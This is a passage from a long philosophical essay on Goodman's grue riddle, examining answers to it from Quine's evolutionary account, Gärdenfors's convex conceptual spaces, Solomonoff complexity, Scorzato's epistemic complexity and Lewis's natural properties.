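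McCarthy doubted some of what Quine took to be innate. Quine's account suggests that a child should find "yellow" easier to learn than "apple", because learning "apple" also requires learning where one apple ends and the next begins. McCarthy observed that children learn colour words late even when their parents try to teach them early, and suggested that babies can tell one object from another long before they talk. If so, what is innate may include some kinds of object as well as a spacing of qualities like colour and shape.

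### The evolutionary argument

The innate spacing might have had nothing to do with the world. A creature could inherit a tendency to generalise from red berries to red sunsets, and its expectations about food would be poor. Quine asks why our own spacing matches the groupings that matter in nature well enough for our inductions to tend to come out right. His answer can be set out in five steps:

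1. Creatures differ in their innate spacings, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' spacings.
2. A creature's spacing affects what it expects, for example which berries it expects to be safe.
3. Creatures whose expectations are often wrong leave fewer descendants on average.
4. The spacings that have led to successful predictions have therefore become more common.
5. The spacings that creatures have today fit the world well enough to go on producing successful predictions.

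In Quine's version of the third step, creatures whose inductions always fail have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), a blog post about the essay, qualifies the first step by saying that we inherit dispositions to form standards of similarity, not the standards themselves. The argument still works as long as different dispositions tend to produce different standards.

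Quine called natural selection a plausible partial explanation of why our expectations match the regularities in nature. One important reason it is only partial is that it takes for granted that nature contains regularities. Quine thought that science had established this and that we couldn't ask for more, so he didn't try to explain why there are regularities.

### The circle

Biologists learnt about inheritance and selection by generalising from fossils, breeding experiments and living species. The evolutionary argument therefore uses induction to explain why induction works. Quine admits this but says the objection does not impress him, because he sees philosophy as continuous with science and does not think it has to give science a foundation first. On his view, we can use everything we know, including biology, to find out how creatures like us come to predict better than chance.

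Quine's appeal to evolution is a reasonable way to explain our inductive success to someone who already accepts that we have it, but it would not convince someone who doubts that our inductions will succeed. Some people might expect every run of successes to end and every run of failures to be followed by success. Their predictions would nearly always have been wrong, so by their own rule they should expect the next ones to be right. This defence is circular in much the same way as using induction to defend induction. Quine could reply that our biology is a detailed theory with many successes and that these people have nothing like it, but they would not accept past successes as a sign of future ones.

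The same circularity affects the last step of the argument. The record shows at most that inherited spacings have worked so far. To conclude that they will keep working, we have to project the predicate "reliable" rather than "reliable until t and unreliable afterwards", which fits the same record.

### Selection before the switch date

The riddle of grue also arises for natural selection, which cannot separate green-sorters from grue-sorters until t. In one hypothetical case, birds live among green berries, which make them ill, and blue berries, which are good to eat. A bird that sorts by green learns to avoid green berries, while one that sorts by grue learns to avoid grue berries. Before t these are the same berries, so both birds thrive. After t, any blue berry the grue-sorter meets for the first time is grue and any green one is bleen, so the grue-sorter avoids the good berries and eats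 the ones that make it ill.

Grue-sorters whose switch date t fell a thousand years ago would have left few descendants. But selection has not removed those whose t is still to come, because so far they have eaten exactly the same berries as the green-sorters. The birds alive today could all be green-sorters, or all grue-sorters with t next Tuesday, and we could not tell which from their evolutionary history.

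One reply is that grue-sorters never existed, so selection did not have to remove them. A grue-sorting bird presumably needs an internal clock as well as eyes, and the clock brings no benefit before t. If the clock uses energy, selection will work against it long before t, and if it uses none, mutations are likely to break it. Also, if grue-sorters with future switch dates were common now, they would probably have been common in earlier centuries too, unless the present is special. Some lineages would then have reached their dates in every generation, and naturalists would have recorded animals that suddenly reversed their tastes, but they have reported none.

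Both replies are good biology, and they give anyone who trusts biology a reason to think that there are few or no grue-sorters. But both generalise from past organisms to present ones, so using them to solve the riddle would be circular.

### Useful and true

Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures to reproduce, which may not be an accurate picture of the world. A bird that treats harmless hoverflies as wasps misses some meals but doesn't get stung, and it may do better than a bird that spends time telling them apart.

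In *Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions* (2010), Mark, Marion and Hoffman used evolutionary games to test how far natural selection could favor useful perception over accurate perception. Simulated animals choose among territories that contain different amounts of a resource. Some perceive the amounts accurately, while others perceive only coarse categories that correspond to how much the resource would benefit them. Strategies that bring more benefit become more common in the next generation, and in some of the games perceiving more detail reduces an animal's net benefit. They found that accurate perception could die out in competition with perception tuned to benefit.

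A small example shows why. An animal feeds in ponds between 0 and 100 centimetres deep, with every depth equally likely. Ponds 50 centimetres deep are best and give it 50 units of food, and it gets one unit less for every centimetre deeper or shallower. It can choose among three ponds.

- An animal that sees the exact depths always picks the best pond and gets 37.5 units on average.
- An animal that sees only whether each pond is shallower or deeper than 50 centimetres gets 25, the same as if it chose blindly.
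- An animal that sees only whether each pond is between 25 and 75 centimetres deep gets about 34.4.

If exact vision uses up more than about 3.1 units, the animal that sorts ponds into "25 to 75" and "everything else" does best. But the second class includes both puddles and the deepest ponds, so selection has favoured a class that looks gerrymandered to anyone interested in depth.

The result depends on the animal having only one use for ponds. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill, Jara-Ettinger and Scholl ran simulations with several independent goals. They argued that perception does not reorganise whenever a creature's goal changes, so the same perceptions have to serve many goals. As they added goals, the difference between perception tuned to benefit and accurate perception disappeared.

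The ponds show how this can happen. Suppose the animal sometimes has to wade across a pond, and shallower is better. Knowing whether a pond is between 25 and 75 centimetres deep doesn't help, because ponds inside and outside that range both average 50 centimetres, but knowing whether it is deeper than 50 centimetres does. An animal that perceives both facts can feed and wade sensibly, and the two facts together identify which quarter of the full range of depths each pond falls in. The animal then has a coarse but accurate measure of depth, although selection favoured each perception only for its usefulness.

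The appeal to evolution is therefore stronger for groupings that serve many purposes than for those that serve one. This fits Mill's observation that members of the best classes share many properties beyond those we used to define the class. The appeal is weaker where a creature has few needs, or where a distinction made no difference to its ancestors. For example, our ancestors did not need to tell isotopes of uranium apart to survive.

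### How science replaces innate similarity

Quine thought that experience changes the inherited spacing and that scientists eventually replace it, one field at a time. To the untrained eye, a marsupial mouse is more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but a zoologist who classifies by ancestry puts it closer to the kangaroo. Khalidi describes such revision as typical of science. Scientists refine their categories until the members share important properties that support new generalisations.

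Quine thought that a mature science no longer needs a general notion of similarity. Chemists can compare two samples by the molecules they contain, counting molecules as the same if they have the same elements arranged in the same way. Solubility is another of Quine's examples. We call a lump of sugar soluble even if it never gets wet, and without chemistry we could justify this only by saying that it is the same kind of thing as lumps that have dissolved. Once chemists know which structures dissolve in water, they can refer to the structure instead of the kind.

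Goodman and Quine both think that the word "similar" becomes unnecessary once we can say exactly what things have in common. Goodman takes this as a reason to distrust similarity, while Quine thinks that no longer needing the word is a sign that a science has matured. Quine also holds that our judgments of similarity depend on our theories but purport to be about "an objective relation in the world", a claim McCarthy thought questionable. In a note that Hubálek (2025) quotes, Quine treats relative similarity, but not kinds, as objective, so he is not a straightforward realist about kinds.

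Colour is Quine's main example of a quality that matters to us much more than it does to physics. He called it "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles", and *Simple Colours* remarks that most philosophers would agree with at least the second half. Quine's explanation is that colour helped our ancestors find food, since it often shows whether fruit is ripe.

Gems show how colour can mislead. Emerald and peridot are both green, but emerald usually gets its colour from traces of chromium and peridot from iron. Chromium also makes rubies red. A child would group the emerald with the peridot, while a mineralogist interested in the cause of the colour would group it with the ruby. The mineralogist still expects the next emerald to be green, because chromium in beryl absorbs much of the red and violet light and lets the green through. This explains why emeralds are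 green without treating green things as a kind, though the evidence that chromium will keep behaving this way after t is still inductive.

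## Natural concepts as convex regions

Quine pictured our innate sense of similarity as a spacing of qualities but did not say what shape the space has. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a similar picture into a theory of concepts that represents information with geometrical structures instead of symbols or connections between neurons. In this theory, things are points in a space, the distance between two points represents how dissimilar the things are, and a concept is a region. Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties occupy convex regions, which have no gaps or dents, and argued that this requirement distinguishes green from grue.

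### Conceptual spaces

A quality dimension is a respect in which things differ by degree, such as temperature or brightness. Some dimensions come only in groups, called domains. For example, anything that has a hue also has some saturation and brightness, so these three dimensions form the domain of colour. Brightness runs up a vertical axis from black to white. Hue runs in a circle around the axis, from yellow through green, blue, violet, red and orange back to yellow. Saturation, the intensity of a colour, is the distance from the axis.

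Researchers usually estimate such a space from people's judgments, using a method that Scholz (2025) describes in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*. People rate how similar pairs of colour patches are, and a program arranges the patches so that the distances between them fit the ratings as closely as possible. Suppose people put red and orange 3 units apart, orange and yellow 4, and red and yellow 7. These three colours fit exactly on a line. If people put every pair 5 units apart, the colours would not fit on a line, but they would form a triangle in a plane. The program does not label the dimensions it finds, so researchers have to work out what each one represents.

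Douven and Gärdenfors report in *What Are Natural Concepts?* that people's similarity judgments largely agree in many domains. They also allow for some of the dependence on context that Goodman complained of. An avocado is a fruit to a biologist and a vegetable to a cook, and the theory can represent this by weighting the dimensions differently in the two settings.

### Convexity and prototypes

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points lies entirely within it. A ball is convex, but a ring and a crescent are not. Gärdenfors proposed that a natural property is a convex region of a single domain. A concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains, including colour, shape and taste, with information about how those regions are correlated.

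Convex regions are easy to learn. If green is convex, a child who learns that two shades are green can conclude that every shade between them is green too. Convex regions are also easy to remember if each concept has a prototype, a most typical instance, and we assign everything else to the nearest prototype. Suppose the prototypes of cold, warm and hot water are at 10, 40 and 60 degrees. Someone who remembers these three numbers can classify water of any temperature. Water at 30 degrees, for example, counts as warm because it is closer to 40 than to 10 or 60. The boundaries fall halfway between neighbouring prototypes, at 25 and 50 degrees, so each word covers an unbroken stretch of the scale.

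The same rule produces convex regions in spaces with more dimensions, as long as we measure distance in straight lines. The points closer to one prototype than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary midway between the two. The region around a prototype is where all these sides overlap, and an overlap of convex regions is convex.

However, prototypes cannot explain where concepts come from. Douven and Gärdenfors point out that a prototype is the most typical member of a category, so the category has to exist first. Gärdenfors had suggested that people find the prototype by averaging the members they have met, but that requires already knowing which things are members.

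The convexity criterion also admits too many concepts. Any flat cut through a convex space divides it into two convex parts, and few of those parts are what we would call natural concepts. Scholz's example is "non-black", one of the predicates that Quine excluded to solve the raven paradox. Black is at one end of colour space, so the rest of the space can still be convex without it. "Non-green" fails the test, because a straight line from a greenish yellow to a greenish blue passes through green. Gärdenfors therefore treats convexity as necessary for a natural property but perhaps not sufficient.

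### Is grue convex?

To represent grue, we need a dimension for the date on which a thing is first examined, as well as the dimensions of colour. We can put typical green at 0 and typical blue at 10 on a scale of hue, with the boundary at 5. A stone with a hue of 0 first examined a year before t is grue, and so is a stone with a hue of 10 first examined four years after t. Two fifths of the way along the line between them is a stone with a hue of 4 first examined a year after t. This stone is green and was not examined before t, so it is bleen rather than grue. Grue is therefore not convex, whereas green is, because it covers all hues below 5 at every date.

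In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato notes that Gärdenfors used the altered definition of "grue" that Chart warned about. The argument works with either definition.

Believers in grue can reply by choosing different dimensions. Suppose their basic colour scale matches ours for things examined before t and is reversed for everything else, so that our 0 becomes their 10. On their scale, grue is convex because grue things fall below 5 at every date, while green is not, because green things fall below 5 before t and above 5 afterwards. Gärdenfors granted in 1990 that such a space is easy to construct. Goodman found a symmetry between two vocabularies, and the same symmetry holds between these two sets of coordinates, so convexity can favour green only if we have some reason to prefer our dimensions.

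One possible reason is that perception gives us our dimensions. The axes of colour space have to fit people's similarity judgments, and scientists have connected the shape of the space to the light-sensitive cells of the retina. But if t is still in the future, all the judgments collected so far come from before t, when the two scales agree, so they fit both spaces equally well. The retina responds to light and not to dates, but we know this only by generalising from eyes examined before t.

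Measurement may provide a less subjective reason. Scorzato argues that a single direct measurement always gives a value with one unbroken range of error. A thermometer can read 20 degrees, give or take one, but it cannot read "either 20 or 30, give or take one". Suppose a gemologist measures the colour of a newly found green emerald at about time t, with a clock too imprecise to show whether t has passed. On our scale the result is a small range around green. On the other scale it splits into two ranges, one near 0 and one near 10. We therefore seem to work out grue from a colour and a date rather than measure it directly, and Scorzato argues from this that theories about grue are more complex.

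This is a better answer than the appeal to perception because it identifies something that goes wrong with grue at t. But it still relies on our expectation that colour-measuring instruments will work at t as they do now. Scholz seems right to conclude that Gärdenfors has given a better description of which predicates people project but has not justified projecting them.

### What an engineer would choose

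Douven and Gärdenfors try to narrow down the convex regions by treating concepts as a design problem. They imagine an engineer who has to equip a creature with concepts. The creature competes for scarce resources and must avoid mistakes such as eating a poisonous mushroom. It has limited memory, cannot perceive very small differences, and must learn quickly and communicate with others. The engineer does not know what kind of world the creature will live in, or how common each type of mushroom is there.

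A good set of concepts for this creature would be small enough to remember, detailed enough to guide its actions, and learnable from a few examples. Each concept would have a prototype that represents its members well, and the prototypes of different concepts would be easy to tell apart. These aims can conflict. A carpenter benefits from separate concepts for a ball-peen hammer and a tack hammer, but for most people the distinction wastes memory. A shade in the middle of the green region represents green things best, but vivid shades near the surface of colour space are easier to tell apart. Douven and Gärdenfors propose that natural concepts are those that best balance these aims overall.

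Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal had already tested part of this idea in 2007. They scored each way of dividing up colours by adding the similarity of every pair within a category to the dissimilarity of every pair split between categories:

W = Σ sim(x, y) over pairs in the same category + Σ [1 − sim(x, y)] over pairs in different categories.

Suppose shades a and b have a similarity of 0.9, b and c of 0.3, and a and c of 0.2. Grouping a with b and leaving c on its own scores 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.4. Grouping b with c scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.2, and grouping a with c scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.0.

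Regier, Kay and Khetarpal applied this score to 330 standard colour chips and searched for the best divisions into three, four, five and six categories. The results closely resembled the colour vocabularies of many languages, and Douven and Gärdenfors report that all the categories were convex. Some quite different divisions scored almost as well, which may explain why some languages divide colours differently. The method depends on colour space being lopsided. If the space were perfectly symmetrical around the axis from black to white, rotating the best division by any angle would produce another that was just as good.

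Experiments on learning give similar evidence. In 2013, Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths showed people the names given to some colours and asked them to name the rest. The next group of learners saw examples taken from these answers. Over thirteen generations of learners, the colour categories came to resemble those of existing languages.

This is good evidence that limits on memory and learning shape our colour concepts. It does not show how many concepts a creature should have, because Regier and colleagues set the number of categories themselves. It also comes from the domain psychologists have studied most thoroughly, as Douven and Gärdenfors acknowledge.

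### Regions in learned representations

Douven and Gärdenfors suggested that neural networks could supply similarity spaces for other domains without human ratings. Shani tried this in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026), using items that people had sorted into categories such as birds and carpenter's tools. A trained model represented each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program grouped the items by the straight-line distance between their embeddings. The groups matched the human categories for about 61% of the items, the best result among six methods that did not learn from people's labels. A classifier trained on the labels reached about 83%.

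Shani did not test whether the human categories were convex in this space, but convexity would not have been enough, because a convex region can include unrelated things if the distances in the space are wrong. In one error, the model placed "crowbar" close to "crow", apparently because the words share a fragment, and nine of the ten items nearest to it were birds. A convex region drawn around those birds could easily include the crowbar.

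Scholz also cites a 2025 study of deep networks by Lenka Tětková, Thea Brüsch and colleagues as evidence for the theory. Convexity in a network's earlier layers would be more informative than convexity in its last layer. Many networks classify an input by computing a linear score for each category in their last layer and choosing the category with the highest score. This rule makes each category's region convex in that layer, even if the training labels were random, but it does not guarantee convexity in earlier layers.

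### Economical or natural?

Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, argue that Gärdenfors's theory explains which concepts are economical for us, not which are natural. They separate two problems. There are far too many possible predicates, so the first is how to select a few, and convexity and good design can help with this. The second is how to ensure that the selected predicates pick out real divisions in the world, and they argue that criteria concerned only with our minds cannot do this. They call what the theory describes "cognitive sparseness".

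Their main example is fictional kinds. Orcs and wizards do not exist, but our concepts of them are probably as easy to learn and remember as our concepts of animals, and may well be convex, in which case the theory would count them as natural. This example is less damaging than it looks, because a defender could say that convexity tells us which ways of sorting possible things are good, and that whether any such things exist is a separate question. For example, chemists could have a good concept of an element before anyone had found a sample.

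Kinds with real members seem to make the point better. Green is a convex region of colour space, but knowing that a gem is green tells us little about its chemistry. Emerald and peridot, for example, are both green but differ chemically. The design argument cannot solve this problem, because the engineer knows nothing specific about the world. Douven and Gärdenfors accept some of this. They deny that the best concepts reflect "some fundamental blueprint of the physical or mental world", though they expect a creature to refine its concepts as it learns about its world.

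Like Quine, Gärdenfors relies on evolution to connect our concepts to the world. Scholz and Vosgerau object that natural selection favours useful concepts rather than accurate ones. They add that the theory works best for concepts close to perception, such as colours and tastes, while many scientific concepts are abstract and have no obvious quality dimensions.

In their alternative, which Vosgerau calls ecological empiricism, natural concepts refer to properties we discover by interacting with the world. We learn how our actions are correlated with what we then perceive, and some of these correlations depend on us more than others do. For example, people eat spaghetti with a fork and spoon by convention, while the fact that a long rod held crosswise won't go through a narrow doorway depends mainly on the rod and the doorway. On this view, scientific measurement is a refined way of interacting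 with things that reduces the influence of the person measuring.

This gives the world a larger part in forming concepts than the design argument does, and it explains why a chemist's categories might improve on a child's. It does less to answer Goodman, since every correlation found so far holds equally well "until t". Measurement doesn't provide ready-made dimensions either. Scholz draws on Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, which describes how scientists tried to use the boiling point of water as a fixed point. To check that water always boils at the same temperature, they needed a reliable thermometer, but to make one they needed fixed points. They made progress by finding and removing sources of variation, such as contamination of the water, and so improved their instruments and their concept of temperature together.

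## Can description length rule out grue?

A Bayesian who gives "all emeralds are grue" a low enough prior will expect green emeralds after t. The usual reason for a low prior is that the grue hypothesis is more complicated, but it can be stated just as briefly in a language that has the word "grue". In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a measure of simplicity that seems to depend much less on vocabulary. The measure is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

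### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

A universal computer, or universal machine, can imitate any other computer if it has the right program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, on a universal machine U, is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U output x:

K_U(x) = min {length of p : U(p) = x}.

A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. On any machine, there are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

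A hypothesis H also has a complexity, K(H), if a program can calculate the probabilities that H gives to observations. The Solomonoff prior is

P(H) = 2^(−K(H)),

so every extra bit halves the probability. Coin tosses make this less arbitrary than it looks. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular 10-bit program comes up about once in a thousand attempts, and a particular 30-bit program about once in a billion. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes the prior as a combination of Occam's advice to prefer simple hypotheses and Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the data. No computable hypothesis gets a probability of zero.

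Suppose the green hypothesis takes 10 bits to write as a program and a grue hypothesis takes 30. Realistic programs would be longer, but only the difference matters. The green hypothesis then starts 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable as the grue hypothesis. Even if there were a 30-bit grue hypothesis for every day of the next century, all of them together would be only about 3.5% as probable as the green hypothesis.

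Some switches take fewer bits to describe than others, because some numbers have short descriptions. Hutter shows that after n identical observations, the probability of a different one next is roughly 2^(−K(n)). Someone using this prior would therefore give a blue emerald a slightly higher probability after 1,048,576 (2²⁰) green ones than after a similar number with no short description. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but points out that people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000 for much the same reason.

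### The invariance theorem

All these lengths are relative to a machine, and the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To prove it, take an interpreter, which is a program that makes U imitate V. If we put the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x, U will output x. So the shortest program for x on U is longer than the one on V by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works with U and V swapped, so we can set the constant c to the length of the longer interpreter. If c is 1,000 bits and a string has a complexity of a million bits on one machine, its complexity on the other differs by at most 0.1%.

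The green and grue hypotheses are only 10 and 30 bits long, so if description lengths can differ by up to 1,000 bits between universal machines, either hypothesis could be the shorter. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists grue among the problems that need more work, because new predicates can make the grue hypothesis the simpler one.

| Machine | Green | Grue | Prior odds |
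|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 bits | 30 bits | about a million to one for green |
| With grue as a basic term | 30 bits | 10 bits | about a million to one for grue |
| Ordinary, with a shortcut for grue | 11 bits | 1 bit | 1,024 to one for grue |

The machine with the shortcut outputs the grue hypothesis when given the program "0". If a program starts with 1, the machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. Every other hypothesis therefore needs a program exactly one bit longer than before, so the relative probabilities of all hypotheses except grue are the same on both machines. Emeralds examined before t cannot change any of the odds in the table, because those observations have a probability of 1 under both hypotheses.

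Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that the theorem is about long sequences. For any two fixed machines, a sequence's complexity per symbol becomes the same on both as the sequence grows. But the difference between its complexities on two machines "can be literally anything" if we choose the machines after fixing the sequence.

Hutter suggests lengthening the sequence to include everything we already know. If the record contains all of science and not just a few emeralds, the predictions of reasonable machines should differ less. This helps against the shortcut, because the hypothesis must now also account for the data of optics and mineralogy, which the one-bit program does not output. But a machine could insert a switch at t into every program that lacks the twenty extra bits needed to turn it off. On this machine, a version of all science that switches at t remains about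 a million times as probable as the ordinary version, however long the record before t is. Hutter's suggestion works only if we can exclude this machine as unreasonable.

### What the theory guarantees

A bad machine is nevertheless wrong only to a limited extent. Suppose that a computable probability distribution μ generates a sequence of ones and zeros, such as a record of green and blue emeralds. Someone with the Solomonoff prior predicts each digit by averaging over all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. Let M be the resulting probability that the next digit is 1, and m the true one. The total expected squared error over the whole infinite sequence has a limit, which goes back to Solomonoff:

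Σ E[(M − m)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ).

The average includes μ itself, with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so it gives any finite sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. Taking logarithms gives an expected shortfall of at most K(μ) ln 2, which is the form of the bound in Hutter. The shortfall is a sum over the digits, and by Pinsker's inequality each digit contributes at least twice its expected squared error.

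If all emeralds are green, and the green hypothesis takes 30 bits on some bad machine, the total squared error is at most about 10.4. An artificial prior shows how the mistakes come to an end. It includes ten grue-like hypotheses, on which emeralds are blue starting with the first one examined after t, the second one, and so on up to the tenth. The first hypothesis has a probability of 7/8, each later one is an eighth as probable as the one before, and the green hypothesis gets the remaining 2⁻³⁰. Someone with this prior is 87.5% sure that the first emerald after t will be blue. When it turns out green, the first hypothesis is refuted, the second rises to a probability of 7/8, and the person is again 87.5% sure that the next emerald will be blue. After ten such mistakes, with a total squared error of about 7.7, only the green hypothesis remains.

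This guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. On the machine with grue as a basic term, every prediction before t may be excellent and the first one after t badly wrong. Hutter concedes that the bound guarantees nothing about the next observation, and that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary. The limit also depends on the machine, and on some machines the green hypothesis takes a million bits.

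No one can make these predictions exactly, either, because no program can calculate K(x) for every x. Defenders of the theory reply that computable approximations exist. When critics object to the choice of machine, defenders reply that different Solomonoff priors converge with enough data. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies conflict, since the approximations need not converge. An argument that Putnam used against Carnap shows a problem with the approximations. Given any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a next digit to which it gave no more than 50%. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. As Sterkenburg points out, a computable approximation therefore loses the property that made the ideal attractive, eventual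 success on every computable sequence.

### Does a grue detector need a clock?

Perhaps we should measure description length on a machine whose basic operations match those of our instruments. If a grue detector needs a clock as well as a colour sensor, then on that machine a program for recognising grue things should be longer than one for recognising green things.

Richard Swinburne made the related point in 1968 that a person can tell that something is green without knowing the time, but cannot tell that it is grue. A forum essay, *Neutral and Relative Perspectives on Color*, illustrates this with a princess from a country where people see in grue and bleen. The essay uses the altered definition, on which a green thing stops being grue at t. A kidnapper puts the princess to sleep, wakes her either before or after t without saying which, and asks her the colour of a green emerald. To answer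 correctly, she would have to see the emerald differently after t even though she has no information about the date.

The essay admits that a philosopher from the princess's country could tell the same story about one of us, but replies that a colour classification is neutral if it ignores the time, and that evolution had no reason to build a date into ours. One commenter thought that writing "green" and "grue" as computer functions would make it obvious which was more contrived. The essayist answered that programmers from the two countries would each write a short program that takes a wavelength and returns a colour word, and that one of them would be surprised after t, but nobody could say beforehand which.

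This answer seems right, because the number of inputs a detector needs depends on what its sensor does after t. We expect a sensor without a clock to go on responding to the same wavelengths, and so to go on detecting green. People who project grue expect the same sensor to go on detecting grue, so they will say that a green detector needs a clock. Every test of a sensor so far took place before t, when it detected both, so these tests cannot settle the disagreement. The clock gives anyone who accepts ordinary physics an excellent reason to prefer the green machine, but the argument relies on our expectation that sensors will not start responding to different wavelengths at t, which is an induction of the same kind as the one about emeralds.

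### Measuring complexity and observation together

In 2025 Scorzato proposed that we cannot define the complexity of a theory without also saying what we can measure directly. The proposal starts from the fact that any theory can be made to look simple by collecting all its equations into one quantity, Ξ, and writing the theory as Ξ = 0. In a language with a symbol for Ξ, the theory takes only a few characters to write, so Scorzato calls dependence on language "fatal" to Kolmogorov complexity as a guide to choosing theories.

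The remedy is to restrict which restatements count as the same theory. Each theory must list the quantities treated as directly measurable and state a precision for each. Two formulations count as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. The epistemic complexity of a theory is the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation, in any language. This excludes Ξ = 0 for realistic theories, because no instrument measures Ξ directly with the precision the original theory requires.

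Scorzato illustrates this with a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. The theory needs two assumptions, that people in general rarely lie and that supposed former residents of Bielefeld always do. Its supporters could shorten the theory by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those supposed residents and saying only that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use the new word throughout science without losing accuracy, they would need data that nobody has collected on whether each person in every survey and historical study had claimed to live in Bielefeld.

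Grue has the same difficulty, and a measurement of grue near time t would also have a broken range of error. Suppose that long after t someone opens a box of green emeralds with no record of when anyone first examined them. We can see that they are green, but we can't tell whether they are grue or bleen. To match the green theory's accuracy, the grue theory has to start from colour and date and then define grue, which makes it longer.

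The proposal improves on pure description length because a new word alone no longer makes a theory simpler. But the example of the box depends on our habits of record-keeping. We don't record when we first examined each emerald, because we think it makes no difference. A community that projected grue would have labelled every stone with a date, and might not have recorded its colour separately. Scorzato notes a resemblance to Goodman's entrenchment, though the missing records are facts about past practice that nobody can now change. Scorzato also treats the line between direct and derived measurements as largely conventional, and counts the claim that a quantity can be measured to a given precision as one of a theory's assumptions. Those assumptions include how instruments will behave at t.

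Scorzato would not regard this as a failure, because the aim is to state the rule by which scientists discard theories that fit the data. Scorzato thinks that asking why simpler theories should keep succeeding raises Hume's problem again. The proposal is plausible as a description of what scientists do, but it does not give someone who projects grue a reason to stop.

### Planets where grue is an ordinary colour

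A thought experiment about two planets suggests that the world can make grue-like words useful. One planet has several small, mostly green suns that are always in the sky and a large, mostly blue one that rises and sets. Emeralds always look green there and sapphires always look blue, but diamonds look green by night and blue by day. The inhabitants have an ordinary word for this colour, which we would call white. They can apply it without knowing the time or seeing the colour, since they know that diamonds have it and can identify a diamond by its hardness. A word for things that look blue by night and green by day would seem absurd to them. But that is the useful word on the other planet, where the large sun is green and the small ones are blue.

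A long or disjointed definition therefore does not show that a concept is bad. Energy is one of the most useful quantities in physics, even though it is the sum of a term for an object's height, one for the square of its speed, one for its temperature and several for its composition. If we changed the height term so that it no longer matched how gravity works, the sum would be useless.

These examples don't assume the preference they support, because the inhabitants have seen diamonds by day and by night. Suppose they have recorded a thousand sightings of diamonds, half of them by day. Listing the colours takes about a thousand bits. A program given the times can replace the list with a rule, which might take 50 bits even on a machine that has to define the colour from scratch. The saving of 950 bits outweighs a difference of 20 bits between machines. When hypotheses differ about observations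 we already have, the data can outweigh a bad choice of language, and the invariance theorem explains why.

Goodman's switch happens once, at a time t that is still in the future. Until t, a rule with the switch and a rule without it compress the record equally well, apart from the length of the rules themselves, which depends on the choice of machine. The example of the two planets shows how experience can lead people to adopt a strange-looking predicate, but it gives no reason to reject grue before t.

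### From predicates to machines

Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains why Solomonoff's method would succeed. The error bound requires only that every computable hypothesis has some weight, whether or not the simple ones have more. Choosing a universal machine is also provably equivalent to choosing a computable set of positive weights for the hypotheses. Someone who gives grue the most weight can therefore claim to prefer short programs, on a suitable machine. Unless we specify the machine, "prefer the simpler hypothesis" does not favour green.

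Appealing to simplicity turns a preference between predicates into a preference between languages or machines. This is some progress, because a single choice of machine then fixes the odds between all hypotheses, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Prior probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so no machine can make every grue-like hypothesis simple, but one simple grue hypothesis is enough to produce the riddle.

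Hutter calls identifying natural universal machines the most important, and probably the hardest, open problem in the theory of universal induction. Sterkenburg suspects that any argument for a most natural machine would really be an argument for a particular inductive bias, an assumption that helps a learner in some circumstances and misleads it in others. Answering Sterkenburg would require showing that some basic terms fit the world better than others, whatever language we start with.

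## Fundamental properties and essences

If some basic terms fit the world better than others, we can measure simplicity in those terms and ignore every other language. Lewis defended such a view, on which a few fundamental properties determine how good all other groupings are. Essentialists start from particular kinds, such as gold, and hold that the members of each share a property that makes them what they are. These are the two most demanding forms of realism about kinds, since Lewis and the essentialists both specify what makes a grouping good and hold that it doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

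### Perfectly natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, kept the idea that every set of possible objects is a property, but added that an elite minority are natural. This distinction came from David Armstrong, who believed in universals, entities that are wholly present in each thing that has them. Armstrong thought there were only as many universals as we need to account for the resemblances and causal powers of things, so there is no universal for "golden or wooden", for "owned by Fred" or for grue. Lewis did not insist on universals, and was willing to accept as a basic fact that some classes are natural.

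The perfectly natural properties are the most natural ones. Together they are meant to describe the world completely, with little or no redundancy. Lewis expected physicists to find them, so mass and electric charge are plausible candidates, though nobody can yet give the full list.

Perfectly natural properties fix which things are objectively alike. An ideal photocopier would produce a sheet that matched the original down to the arrangement of its electrons and quarks. The two sheets would still differ in countless properties, in the broad sense of the word. For example, they might have different owners. Lewis counts them as duplicates because they have the same perfectly natural properties. This account of likeness avoids the ugly duckling theorem, which applies only if every class counts equally.

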